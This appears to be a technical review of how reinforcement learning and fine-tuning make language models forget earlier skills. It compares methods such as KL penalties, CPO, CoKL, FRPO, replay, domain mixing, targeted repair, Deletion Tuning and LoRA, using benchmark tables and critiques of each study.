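In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look too safe because their tests were old or narrow. One study, for example, used datasets published two to seven years before the model, so the model's pretraining data could have included similar material.

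The study used a new benchmark, MRCL, built from five recent datasets that the model did poorly on before training on them. The models learned the tasks in a fixed order: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. All were multimodal versions of Qwen3, which take images as well as text. The study measured forgetting both in models trained with SFT and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

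The table shows each model's average score over the five tasks, measured on each task just after the model learned it and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

| Method | 2B model (%) | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
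| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 48.8 → 42.3 | 58.7 → 52.2 | Not reported |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but still caused a lot. In one case, the 2B model scored 54.8% on navigation after learning it with GRPO, but reinforcement learning on mathematics then lowered its score to 27.8%.

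The ordinary KL penalty reduced forgetting in experiments by Luo and colleagues, although they conclude that it fails to do so and only makes new tasks harder to learn. It cut the average loss from 11.6 points to 6.5 in the 2B model and from 10.9 to 6.5 in the 4B model. With the penalty, the 2B model also learned much less and finished with a lower score. In the 4B model, the penalty reduced learning by less than a point and raised the final score by 3.7 points.

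In the 2B model, navigation accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss under GRPO, with or without the penalty, and under GSPO. It is the only task whose answer is a sequence of directions. The untrained 4B model scored 3.3% on it in one of Luo and colleagues' baseline tests and 20.8% in the other, so the score depends heavily on how the test is set up. Some of the loss may therefore occur because the model no longer answers in the expected format. Counting the outputs that still contained a sequence of directions would help settle this.

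### How CPO limits drift without old data

Luo and colleagues trace the forgetting to a mismatch between what the penalty measures and what matters. They prove that drift on the old task's prompts limits how far the old score can change:

change in old score ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, measured along the old model's answers. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 1,000 tokens, a D of 0.0001 limits the change to 22 percentage points. At 0.002, the limit is 100 points, which is the reward's full range and so rules nothing out. Low drift on old prompts therefore rules out severe forgetting, but high drift doesn't prove forgetting.

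Measuring D requires the old prompts, which a developer may not have. Continual Policy Optimization, or CPO, replaces it with a quantity that depends only on the model's parameters. For small changes,

D ≈ ½ × sum over parameters of F × (change in the parameter)²

F is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's outputs on the old task depend on that parameter. If two parameters each change by 0.1, the one with an F of 100 adds 0.5 to D and the one with an F of 1 adds 0.005.

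Calculating F also requires old data, so CPO uses a rougher guide. It assumes that the parameters that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones that matter most to it. There is some theory behind this, because the same gradients determine both F and the size of the updates, but the match is only approximate. The method then works as follows:

1. After each task, compare the model's parameters with those from before the task.
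2. In each weight matrix, add the parameters that moved most to a protected set, which grows from task to task.
3. While the model learns the next task, subtract a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected parameters.

Both the choice of parameters and the form of the penalty matter. The 4B model finished at 67.3% with CPO, 56.2% when the protected parameters were chosen at random, and 57.4% when the penalty used squared changes, compared with 55.9% for GSPO with no protection. Squaring makes the penalty for small changes tiny (0.000001 for a change of 0.001), so many protected parameters could drift a little. Luo and colleagues also measured KL on the old tasks directly and found much less drift with CPO than with GSPO.

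CPO was far less effective in the smallest model, which lost 11.5 points, almost as much as with plain GRPO. It also protects nothing during the first task, because the protected set is still empty. A developer who trains a released model once on mathematics would therefore gain nothing from CPO, unless an earlier checkpoint was available to show which parameters had changed.

With CPO, the 4B model kept most of its older abilities. Its average on 11 other benchmarks rose from 59.5% before training to 64.3% with CPO, but fell to 53.1% with GRPO. About four-fifths of CPO's net gain came from three tests of visual mathematics, which resemble one of the training tasks. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, the score fell from 68.2% to 49.4% even with CPO.

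### Penalising drift on the old task

If a developer has kept old prompts, the penalty can measure drift on them directly. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares several ways of doing this in text-only Qwen3 models. The models were first trained with GRPO on 50,000 mathematics problems, then on general chat, where a reward model scored the answers. They therefore lost mathematical ability during reinforcement learning on chat, rather than losing other abilities during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

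During the chat stage, the researchers computed every penalty only on a store of up to 512 mathematics prompts. The reference model was the one produced by mathematics training. They tested both directions of KL divergence, on all answers and on correct answers only, and added their own method, CoKL.

CoKL comes from splitting the KL divergence, averaged over the reference model's answers, into three parts:

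D = (change in the success rate) + Z × (change among correct answers) + (1 − Z) × (change among wrong answers)

Each change is itself a KL divergence, and Z is the reference model's success rate. CoKL penalises only the change among correct answers. In the earlier example, a model uses strategies A, B and C on 50%, 30% and 20% of its tries, and only A and B work. The table compares two ways of reducing C to 4%.

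| New shares of A, B and C (%) | Full KL penalty | CoKL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 36, 4 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 90, 6, 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the model makes fewer mistakes but keeps A and B in proportion. The full penalty discourages this improvement, but CoKL doesn't. The researchers therefore think ordinary penalties force a bad choice. A strong penalty preserves mistakes along with useful behaviour, which blocks learning, while a weak penalty or none lets the model forget.

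The next table gives their normalised scores for mathematics, then chat. In mathematics, 100 means the model kept its full score from before chat training, and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained without a penalty. In chat, 100 is the score after training without a penalty, and 0 is the score before chat training.

| Penalty | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
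| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Reverse KL, correct only | 48 / 87 | 5 / 102 | 4 / 89 |
| Forward KL, correct only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's stored answers, preserved mathematical ability much better than reverse KL in the two larger models. Part of the difference may come from tuning. The researchers chose the penalty coefficients using only the 1.7B model, and the best one for reverse KL was 0.001, the smallest they tried.

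The figure of −340 exaggerates the damage. Without a penalty, the 4B model lost only 5.5 points on MATH500, one of the three mathematics tests, so each further point lost there counts as −18. The damage was still severe. The model's average over the three tests was 69.8% before chat training, 56.0% after training without a penalty and 23.6% after training with reverse KL on all answers. The penalty more than tripled the loss, which suggests that the training run itself became unstable.

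CoKL has the best combined score at every size, but its lead in retention is small or absent. Its raw mathematics average is within 0.4 points of the average for forward KL on correct answers in all three models. Its advantage is in chat, mostly in the smallest model. The theory also doesn't fully match the experiment, because the formulas assume that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. Here the reward came from chat and the penalty from mathematics, so keeping the mathematics success rate fixed shouldn't directly prevent the model from learning to chat.

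Most of the protection came from the stored answers. When the researchers removed the part of CoKL that pulls the model towards them, the 1.7B model's normalised mathematics score fell from 75 to 4. In practice, the method is close to replay, and a developer who can store old prompts could also mix them, or a small share of general text, directly into training. Generating the extra answers also takes time, and the 0.6B model's first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL, compared with 205 with plain GRPO.

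### When SFT causes the forgetting

Researchers have also added KL penalties to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, trained text-only Qwen3 models on worked solutions in science, finance and medicine. In their science runs, SFT lowered the average score on older abilities by 30 to 40 points in models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then added a reverse-KL penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. A weak penalty didn't stop the forgetting, and a strong one held back learning without preserving the old abilities.

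The result with the strong penalty is more informative. A penalty strong enough to block learning should also preserve old abilities if it limits drift on all kinds of prompts. If it was applied only to the new training examples, as is usual, the model could still have drifted on other prompts, which would fit Luo and colleagues' diagnosis.

Sabbaghi and colleagues take a different approach with a method called Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization, or FRPO. They change the earlier training, so that the model loses less when somebody fine-tunes it later by ordinary means. GRPO maximises the model's average reward. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any model within a set KL distance could have, on the assumption that later training will stay within that distance. For each prompt, this works out as

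−λ × ln(average of e^(−reward/λ))

A very large λ gives the ordinary average reward, and a smaller one gives more weight to failures. With rewards of 0 and 1, a problem the model solves half the time is worth 0.50 under GRPO, 0.44 under FRPO with a λ of 2, and 0.28 with a λ of 0.5. A problem it always solves is worth 1 in every case, so making a partly reliable skill fully reliable brings a larger gain under FRPO than under GRPO.

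To test this on mathematics, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model, with GRPO and FRPO. They then used SFT to train each copy on 25,000 coding examples, so SFT caused the forgetting.

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before coding (%) | MATH500 after coding (%) | Coding test after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
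| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

FRPO with a λ of 2 kept 22 points more in mathematics than GRPO, and the two models were equally good at coding. The benefit doesn't change smoothly with λ, since 0.2 worked better than 0.5. Some of this variation could be luck in the mathematics runs, because the scores after coding are averages over three coding runs, but there seems to have been only one mathematics run for each λ. The reward also included a small bonus for giving a final answer. FRPO may have made that habit harder to lose, in which case part of its advantage would be in format.

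FRPO protects only the skill it trains. Training a model on mathematics with FRPO could help it keep that skill through a later coding stage, but FRPO isn't designed to stop the mathematics training from weakening abilities the model already had.

### Using a model's own earlier predictions as the anchor

A fixed reference model can hold back learning because it doesn't improve as training goes on. Das, Bhattacharya and Verma (2026), in *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization*, replace it with predictions saved during training. Their method, FSPO, is a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions it makes when shown a correct solution. A program checks the answers, as in RLVR. FSPO combines this on-policy learning with some supervised training, in which the model imitates reference solutions to questions it keeps getting wrong.

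FSPO also saves the aided predictions for selected answers and later pulls the model back towards them. It stores only the most likely next tokens and their probabilities, and groups all other tokens into a single remainder. This takes at most about 5 megabytes, whereas a second copy of a 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes.

Das and colleagues trained two text-only models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, on science questions and tool use, but not on mathematics. Olmo's average score on the new tasks rose from 30.5% to 72.4% with FSPO and to 63.2% with GRPO. They report that the FSPO-trained Olmo also retained more of its older abilities, as measured by five benchmarks, than the models trained with other methods.

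The saved predictions may not explain this retention, because they come from the new tasks and contain no examples of the old ones. In tests on biology and tool use, Olmo averaged 64.5% with the full method, 60.1% without the saved predictions and 56.5% when the anchor was the frozen starting checkpoint. Olmo therefore learned the new tasks less well when anchored to its starting checkpoint than with no anchor. These comparisons measured only the new tasks. Running the five older benchmarks on the same three versions would show whether the saved predictions also reduce forgetting.

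## Does adding other training data prevent forgetting?

Adding other training data usually reduces forgetting, but most of the evidence concerns skills that the added data covers. Developers can add data in three ways. They can mix several domains into one reinforcement learning run. They can train on one domain after another, which lets them add a new domain to a finished model. Or they can train mainly on mathematics while replaying examples of general tasks to maintain old skills.

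### Mixing domains in one run

Whether a skill needs its own data in the training mixture depends on how much it gains from training on other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested this with Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output) and tables. They trained some copies of two Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from a single domain, and others on the 18,000 from all six domains combined. Mathematics, code and science scores rose even with training on other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores rose meaningfully only with training in the same domain, perhaps because pretraining had included little of that material.

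The Guru experiments are weak evidence about forgetting because the researchers tested each run every ten steps and kept the version with the best average score, which favours versions from before any serious losses. Two other models, trained on the full collection, beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% over 17 tests, but those tests cover the same six domains as the training data.

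In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a severe loss of coding ability that mixing training data mostly prevented. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on general mathematics problems, Countdown number puzzles, or both. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems.

| Training | MATH500 (%) | Countdown (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
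| None (base model) | 56.4 | 1.1 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| General mathematics | 76.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| Countdown | 67.2 | 76.6 | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| Both | 72.0 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 62.0 |

Countdown training lowered the HumanEval score by 46 points, and adding the general problems reduced the loss to less than four. The mixture may have kept the model from answering in only one narrow format. It couldn't have helped by giving the model programming practice, because neither set contained any code. The scores after general mathematics training also suggest a problem with format, because HumanEval rose by 12 points while MBPP fell by 26. The MBPP prompts included three solved examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the two tests may depend on different ways of answering.

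Mixing didn't help the instruction-tuned version of the same model in this way. Its average on the two coding tests was 72.9% before training, 65.8% after training on general mathematics, 70.5% after Countdown and 67.4% after a mixture of the two. The mixture's result was close to the average of the other two.

Yang and colleagues, whose science-trained model lost 12.9 points on GPQA after mathematics training, also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mix of mathematics, science and logic in a single run. They compared this model with three models each trained on one domain, and with models trained on the same domains one after another.

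| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Logic (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic → science → mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
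| Science → logic → mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

(The paper gives the best sequence an average of 69.99%, slightly above the specialists, but its three scores average 69.3%.)

The mixed model beat the logic specialist by seven points, too large a gap to be noise on a 700-question test. It roughly matched the mathematics and science specialists, and the small differences there could be chance. A second mixed model, trained on puzzles instead of logic, scored 79.9% in mathematics and 41.6% in science. Both mixed models scored two to three points below the specialist in mathematics, so training on several subjects in one run may slightly lower the mathematics score.

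### Training on domains in sequence

The best and worst sequences differ by 13 points on average, although they used the same problems. The order of mathematics and science seems to matter most. Yang and colleagues tested 12 sequences, six with logic and six with puzzles. When mathematics came before science, the models averaged 82.4% in mathematics and 37.7% in science. In the reverse order, they averaged 78.1% and 29.3%, and the two orders' score ranges didn't overlap on either test. The 12 results aren't independent if some runs shared their early stages, which is probable.

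Forgetting can't explain all of this. In the worst sequence, the model learned logic last and still reached only 63.8%, compared with 88.1% for the logic specialist. No later stage could have made it forget logic, so the earlier training must have made logic harder to learn. A final score doesn't show whether the model lost a skill or never fully learned it, which is a good reason to test after every stage.

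In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following, general chat and mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each, and tested it after every stage. They updated only a small set of added parameters.

| Stage | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| After instruction-following | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| After chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
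| After mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |

By the end, the model had lost 1.9 of the 9.9 points it had gained in instruction-following, but it lost 1.7 of those 1.9 points during the chat stage. Mathematics training lowered instruction-following by only 0.2 points and chat by 1.3. In a separate run, training on mathematics alone lowered chat by 0.9 points and instruction-following by 1.1, about as much as the scores vary between repeated samples. However, each stage was a single pass through its prompts, and longer training might lower the scores further.

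Mixing had no advantage in this study. The mixed model averaged 47.8 over eight tests, while models trained in the sequence above and in another that ended with chat both averaged 48.3. One possible reason is that training in sequence let Zhang and colleagues choose separate settings for each domain, including a learning rate five times higher for mathematics than for chat.

CARE-RL limits how much later training stages undo the changes made in earlier ones. After each stage, it finds the main directions in which the parameters moved. During later stages, it multiplies the part of an update that continues in those directions by 1.2 and the part that moves against them by 0.2.

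The full method finished at 62.9 in mathematics, 46.9 in chat and 38.1 in instruction-following. It also used a better reward model for chat, which without the protection gave 62.0, 45.0 and 37.0. The protection added 0.9 to 1.9 points in each domain, a modest gain given that each version appears to have been trained only once. It protects only changes made during earlier reinforcement learning stages, so it does nothing specific for abilities the model had before the first stage.

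### Where domains conflict

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) examined a model's internals to find the source of these losses. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model, on code, mathematics, question answering in many academic subjects, and creative writing.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | QA | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
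| Starting checkpoint | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| After code | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Then mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Then QA | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Then writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| Then mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 |
| All four mixed from the start | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 |

Here the mathematics stage lowered the other scores by at most two points, but the QA training that followed lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points. In a run with the order reversed, mathematics training lowered the QA score by only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues found the opposite with science. Training on mathematics after science reduced science performance, but training on science after mathematics did not reduce mathematics performance.

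The answer format might explain part of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues required a boxed answer in both mathematics and QA, so mathematics training did not discourage the format that QA needed. One study also started from a reasoning model and the other from a base model. Either way, a training order that works well for one model may work badly for another.

Ding and colleagues first compared gradients, the directions in which training on each domain would move the parameters. The gradients for mathematics and QA consistently conflicted or agreed within smaller parts of the model, even though they were almost unrelated across the whole model.

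They then compared the neurons that training on each domain changed most with the neurons that were most active on that domain. For each measure, they took the top 10% of neurons in each layer and divided the number that two domains shared by the number in at least one of the two sets. Random sets would score about 0.05. Every pair of domains scored below 0.19 for the neurons that changed most, but mathematics and QA scored 0.515 for the most active neurons, so they shared about two-thirds of them. QA training can therefore disrupt mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics uses, even if mathematics training barely changed them.

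The direction of the changes also seems to matter. Where code and mathematics training both changed a neuron strongly, they tended to change it in the same direction, and code training raised the mathematics score. The changes from mathematics and QA training went in opposite directions in some early layers and in the same direction in some middle ones.

To test this account, Ding and colleagues undid part of the QA training. They chose 1.3% of the neurons, favouring those that were active in both domains and that QA training had changed a lot in the opposite direction to mathematics training. Restoring these neurons' earlier values raised mathematics accuracy from 59.9% to 61.3%, a fifth of what had been lost, while restoring random neurons lowered it slightly. Restoring a larger selection, 9.8% of the units including parts of the attention layers, recovered 57% of the loss and lowered the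 QA score by only 0.1 points. Only the smaller selection was compared with a random one, so it is less certain that the choice of units mattered in the larger one.

### How a short repair stage works

After the writing stage, 135 more steps of mathematics training restored almost all the lost accuracy, with little change elsewhere. Ding and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the harmful changes lie in directions where small movements greatly increase the error on mathematics. The gradient is steep there, so training on mathematics reverses the harmful changes quickly. If each step removed 2% of the harmful change, only 7% would remain after 135 steps, and the language model would have moved too little to disturb its other skills.

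The measurements support this only in part. Before QA training, the mathematics error curved upward four to seven times more sharply in the chosen directions than in random ones. By the end of QA training, it curved downward in the chosen directions, but the proof assumes that it curves upward during the repair. Some of the recovery may also have little to do with mathematical skill. Code training alone had raised the mathematics score by 16 points, so the score probably depends partly on a general habit, such as finishing an answer within the length limit.

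A repair stage that mixed all four domains restored the mathematics score to only 63.5%, though the other three scores were slightly higher than after the mathematics-only repair. This doesn't show that targeted repair is more efficient, because the mixed stage may have included much less mathematics, only about 38 steps' worth if its 150 steps were divided equally among the domains.

After training a model on mathematics, a developer can try to repair its coding ability by retraining it on code. Ding and colleagues tested this in a shorter training sequence. The early steps improved coding with little effect on mathematics, but mathematics performance declined more noticeably as training continued. Developers therefore need to test both skills during retraining and decide when to stop.

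### Replaying general tasks

Replay tries to prevent the loss while the model is still learning mathematics. RECAP, a method from Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, also adjusts how much each task counts. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL models, which take images as well as text. In the larger experiment, it works as follows:

1. The training program samples equally from three sources. One contains mathematics and other visual reasoning questions. The two replayed sources ask the model to draw a box around a described object and to answer questions about text in images.
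2. The program tracks five losses: correctness and format for the reasoning questions, accuracy and format for the boxes, and prediction of the written answers about text. The last is supervised training, so replay doesn't require every task to have a reward.
3. For each loss, the program compares the average over the latest ten steps with the average over the ten before.
4. The program raises the weight of losses that are still falling or fluctuating, and lowers the weight of losses that have settled.

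The score for each loss is

s = (earlier average / latest average) + (fluctuation / sum of the two averages)

where fluctuation is roughly the standard deviation over the 20 steps. With K losses, the weight of each one is

weight = K × e^(s/5) / (sum of e^(s/5) over all K losses)

The weights average 1. Phan and colleagues found that late in training the format losses had settled, which gave them a score near 1, while the reasoning loss still fluctuated and scored near 1.3. If the other four losses all score 1, the reasoning loss gets a weight of 1.05 and the others get 0.99. The adjustments are therefore small late in training, though they can be larger early on.

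A drawback of the formula is that it can reduce the weight of a task the model is forgetting. Suppose the average loss on a replayed task rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The first term is 0.8 and the second about 0.08, so the score is 0.88. That is lower than the score for a task that hasn't changed, so RECAP would reduce the task's weight.

The table shows six of the nine tests for the 7B model. LISA measures how well the model locates objects, OCRBench v2 how well it reads text in images, and VizWiz how well it answers questions about photographs taken by blind people. The other three test reasoning about images.

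| Test | Before training | Reasoning only | Equal-weight replay | Equal-weight replay with KL penalty | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| VizWiz | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 62.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| MathVision | 9.5 | 24.9 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| MathVerse | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 34.0 | 40.8 |

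Training on reasoning alone improved seven of the nine scores and lowered the other two, LISA and OCRBench v2. Replay prevented the loss on LISA, which closely resembles the replayed task of drawing boxes. Replaying text-reading questions at equal weight didn't preserve the OCRBench v2 score, so replaying a related task doesn't always prevent forgetting.

Equal-weight replay also slowed learning on the reasoning tests, perhaps because only a third of the examples were reasoning questions. Adding a KL penalty lowered those scores further and left the LISA score unchanged, which suggests that replay provided most of the protection against forgetting. RECAP matched or slightly exceeded reasoning-only training on all three reasoning tests. Its improvement over equal-weight replay is surprisingly large, since the two runs used the same data and differed only in the weights. Phan and colleagues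 report one score per method, so repeating the runs would help show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

### Mixing in ordinary text

Replaying tasks requires questions with answers, which are much harder to obtain than ordinary text. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mix text from earlier training into reinforcement learning. Some of this text comes from midtraining, a stage after pretraining that uses more selectively chosen text.

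Their method, unified training, raises the probability of every token in proportion to a weight, whether the token comes from ordinary text or from the model's own answers. Tokens in ordinary text have a weight of 1, and tokens in wrong answers have a weight of 0. Tokens in correct answers have a weight of 1 divided by the share of tries that succeeded. If the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 tries, each token in the correct answers gets a weight of 4. This keeps easy problems, which produce more correct answers, from dominating training.

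Developers can set the share of tokens that comes from each source. Suppose they want 10% of the tokens to come from documents that average 1,000 tokens, and the rest from answers that average 3,000. The program would then sample one document for every three answers.

Adding other text to the training data works much like a forward KL penalty, and unlike GRPO's usual penalty, it can cover subjects other than mathematics. But it trains the model to match that text rather than the starting checkpoint. It may therefore preserve general knowledge better than habits learned after pretraining, such as refusing harmful requests, unless the added text includes examples of them.

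In a controlled experiment, Song and colleagues compared two ways of training a 124-million-parameter model from scratch. Both used 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of midtraining data, which contained worked solutions to reasoning puzzles. Ordinary staged training trained the model on the pretraining text, then on the midtraining data, and then applied reinforcement learning. Unified training introduced the worked solutions towards the end of pretraining and kept them in the mixture throughout reinforcement learning.

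With the same total compute, unified training reached higher pass@1 and pass@16 on the puzzles. This result is better evidence of learning than of retention, because the added data demonstrated the skills that the test measured. Song and colleagues also report that unified training can preserve broader capabilities and leaves the model better prepared to learn new tasks.

### What each practice costs

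Mixing all the domains from the start can take less training than adding them in sequence. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the mixed model needed 1,035 steps, while the four-stage sequence needed 1,215 and the repair another 135. It is harder to have every dataset and reward ready at the beginning. A developer who wants to add mathematics to a released model often has neither, so training in sequence is the practical choice even though the results depend on the order.

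Replay needs less of the old data, but it uses part of every batch. Ordinary text takes the least compute to replay because the model doesn't have to generate and check answers. Developers can skip a repair stage if tests find no damage, but they can repair only the losses they have tested for. Repair can also be long. The 135 steps that restored mathematics were three-quarters as long as the original mathematics stage.

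Adding data may also protect only the skills that developers thought to include. Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all tested their final models only on the domains they had trained them on, so their results don't measure the effect on other domains. Including a domain doesn't protect every skill within it either. For example, the Qwen3-14B model trained on both mathematics and code stopped solving one coding problem entirely.

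When Li and colleagues mixed two kinds of mathematics in training, the model kept its coding scores, which suggests that variety can sometimes protect skills outside the mixture. A more direct test would be to train one model on mathematics alone and another on the same mathematics plus a range of general tasks, leaving safety refusals and tool use out of both. If the second model kept those two skills better, the added data would be protecting skills it doesn't cover.

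## Can forgetting be limited in the weights or repaired afterwards?

Restricting how training changes a model's weights can limit forgetting, and a later stage of training can repair much of it. But most of the evidence comes from SFT, and the few tests after reinforcement learning give conflicting results for LoRA, the best-known way to restrict weight changes.

A model's skills share the same weights, so restricting training to fewer weights, or to ones that matter little to old skills, should reduce the damage. There is some reason to doubt this, because in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, the size of the change in parameters predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

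### Learning by deleting weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, took the idea to an extreme. Their method, Deletion Tuning, never gives a weight a new value and only chooses which weights to set to zero. It works on one matrix in each block of the model, the gate projection, which controls how strongly signals pass through part of that block. Training goes like this:

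1. Freeze the model and give each gate weight a trainable number, G. Nearly all of these start slightly above zero. They mostly start below zero for the few weights that seem least important, judged by their size and the strength of the signals they receive.
2. During training, multiply each weight by 1/(1 + e^(−αG)), which lies between 0 and 1. Raise α steadily from 1,000 to 10,000.
3. After training, keep the weights whose G is positive and set the rest to zero.

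Raising α pushes the multipliers toward 0 or 1. For a weight with a G of 0.001, the multiplier rises from 0.73 at first to 0.99995 at the end. For a weight with a G of −0.001, it falls from 0.27 to 0.00005.

The trained mask removes fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights, or about 3.7 million in an 8B model. The starting mask removes nearly as many, most of them chosen at random, so training mainly changes which weights the mask removes.

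Lu and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train three instruction-tuned Llama models on GSM8K. They compared Deletion Tuning with full fine-tuning, LoRA and random sparse tuning, which trains a random 1% or 0.05% of the weights. The table gives each method's best GSM8K score.

| Model | Before (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA, rank 1 (%) | Random 0.05% (%) | Deletion Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
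| Llama 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 58.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3B | 53.5 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.6 |

Retention was measured as the average score over MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (common sense). With Deletion Tuning, this average stayed within one point of the starting checkpoint's throughout training at all three model sizes. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points lower, and the worst of the LoRA and random sparse runs fell by 5.4 points. The 8B comparison is the most informative because the methods learned equally well at that size. In the 1B model, Deletion Tuning may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

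The number of changed weights can't explain the result, since random sparse tuning at 0.05% changed about as many and the model still forgot. Lu and colleagues credit deletion itself, which can only set a weight to zero. But the location of the changes could also explain it, because random sparse tuning changed weights throughout the model while Deletion Tuning changed only the gate projections. Training 0.05% of the model's weights, chosen at random from the gate projections, would help separate the two explanations.

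The average may also hide larger losses. Four of the six tests offer fixed options, and scores on such tests fell much less in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. If IFEval and HumanEval accounted for the whole 5.4-point loss, they would have fallen by an average of about 16 points each. The tests didn't include GPQA. Lu and colleagues also trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on mathematics, but they measured retention only in the three Llama models.

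### LoRA

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072. Adding their product to W can still change every number in it, but each row of the change must be a combination of A's 16 rows. LoRA therefore limits the rank of the change, but not its size or the number of weights it affects.

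Low-rank changes seem to be enough for reinforcement learning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines that rank-16 LoRA can match full fine-tuning. In the paper's own GRPO experiments, high-rank LoRA sometimes collapsed. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reduced the changes from RLVR to a single direction per matrix, and the model performed almost as well as the fully trained one, which may explain why a low rank is enough. Testing those reduced models outside mathematics would show whether the discarded part of the change causes forgetting.

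LoRA's effect on retention after reinforcement learning is less clear. It didn't prevent forgetting in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, reports that it did. Verma trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on AIME in thinking mode.

| Version | AIME, thinking mode (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 22.2 | 200 |
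| LoRA | 46.7 | 100 |
| On-policy distillation | 47.5 | 200 |

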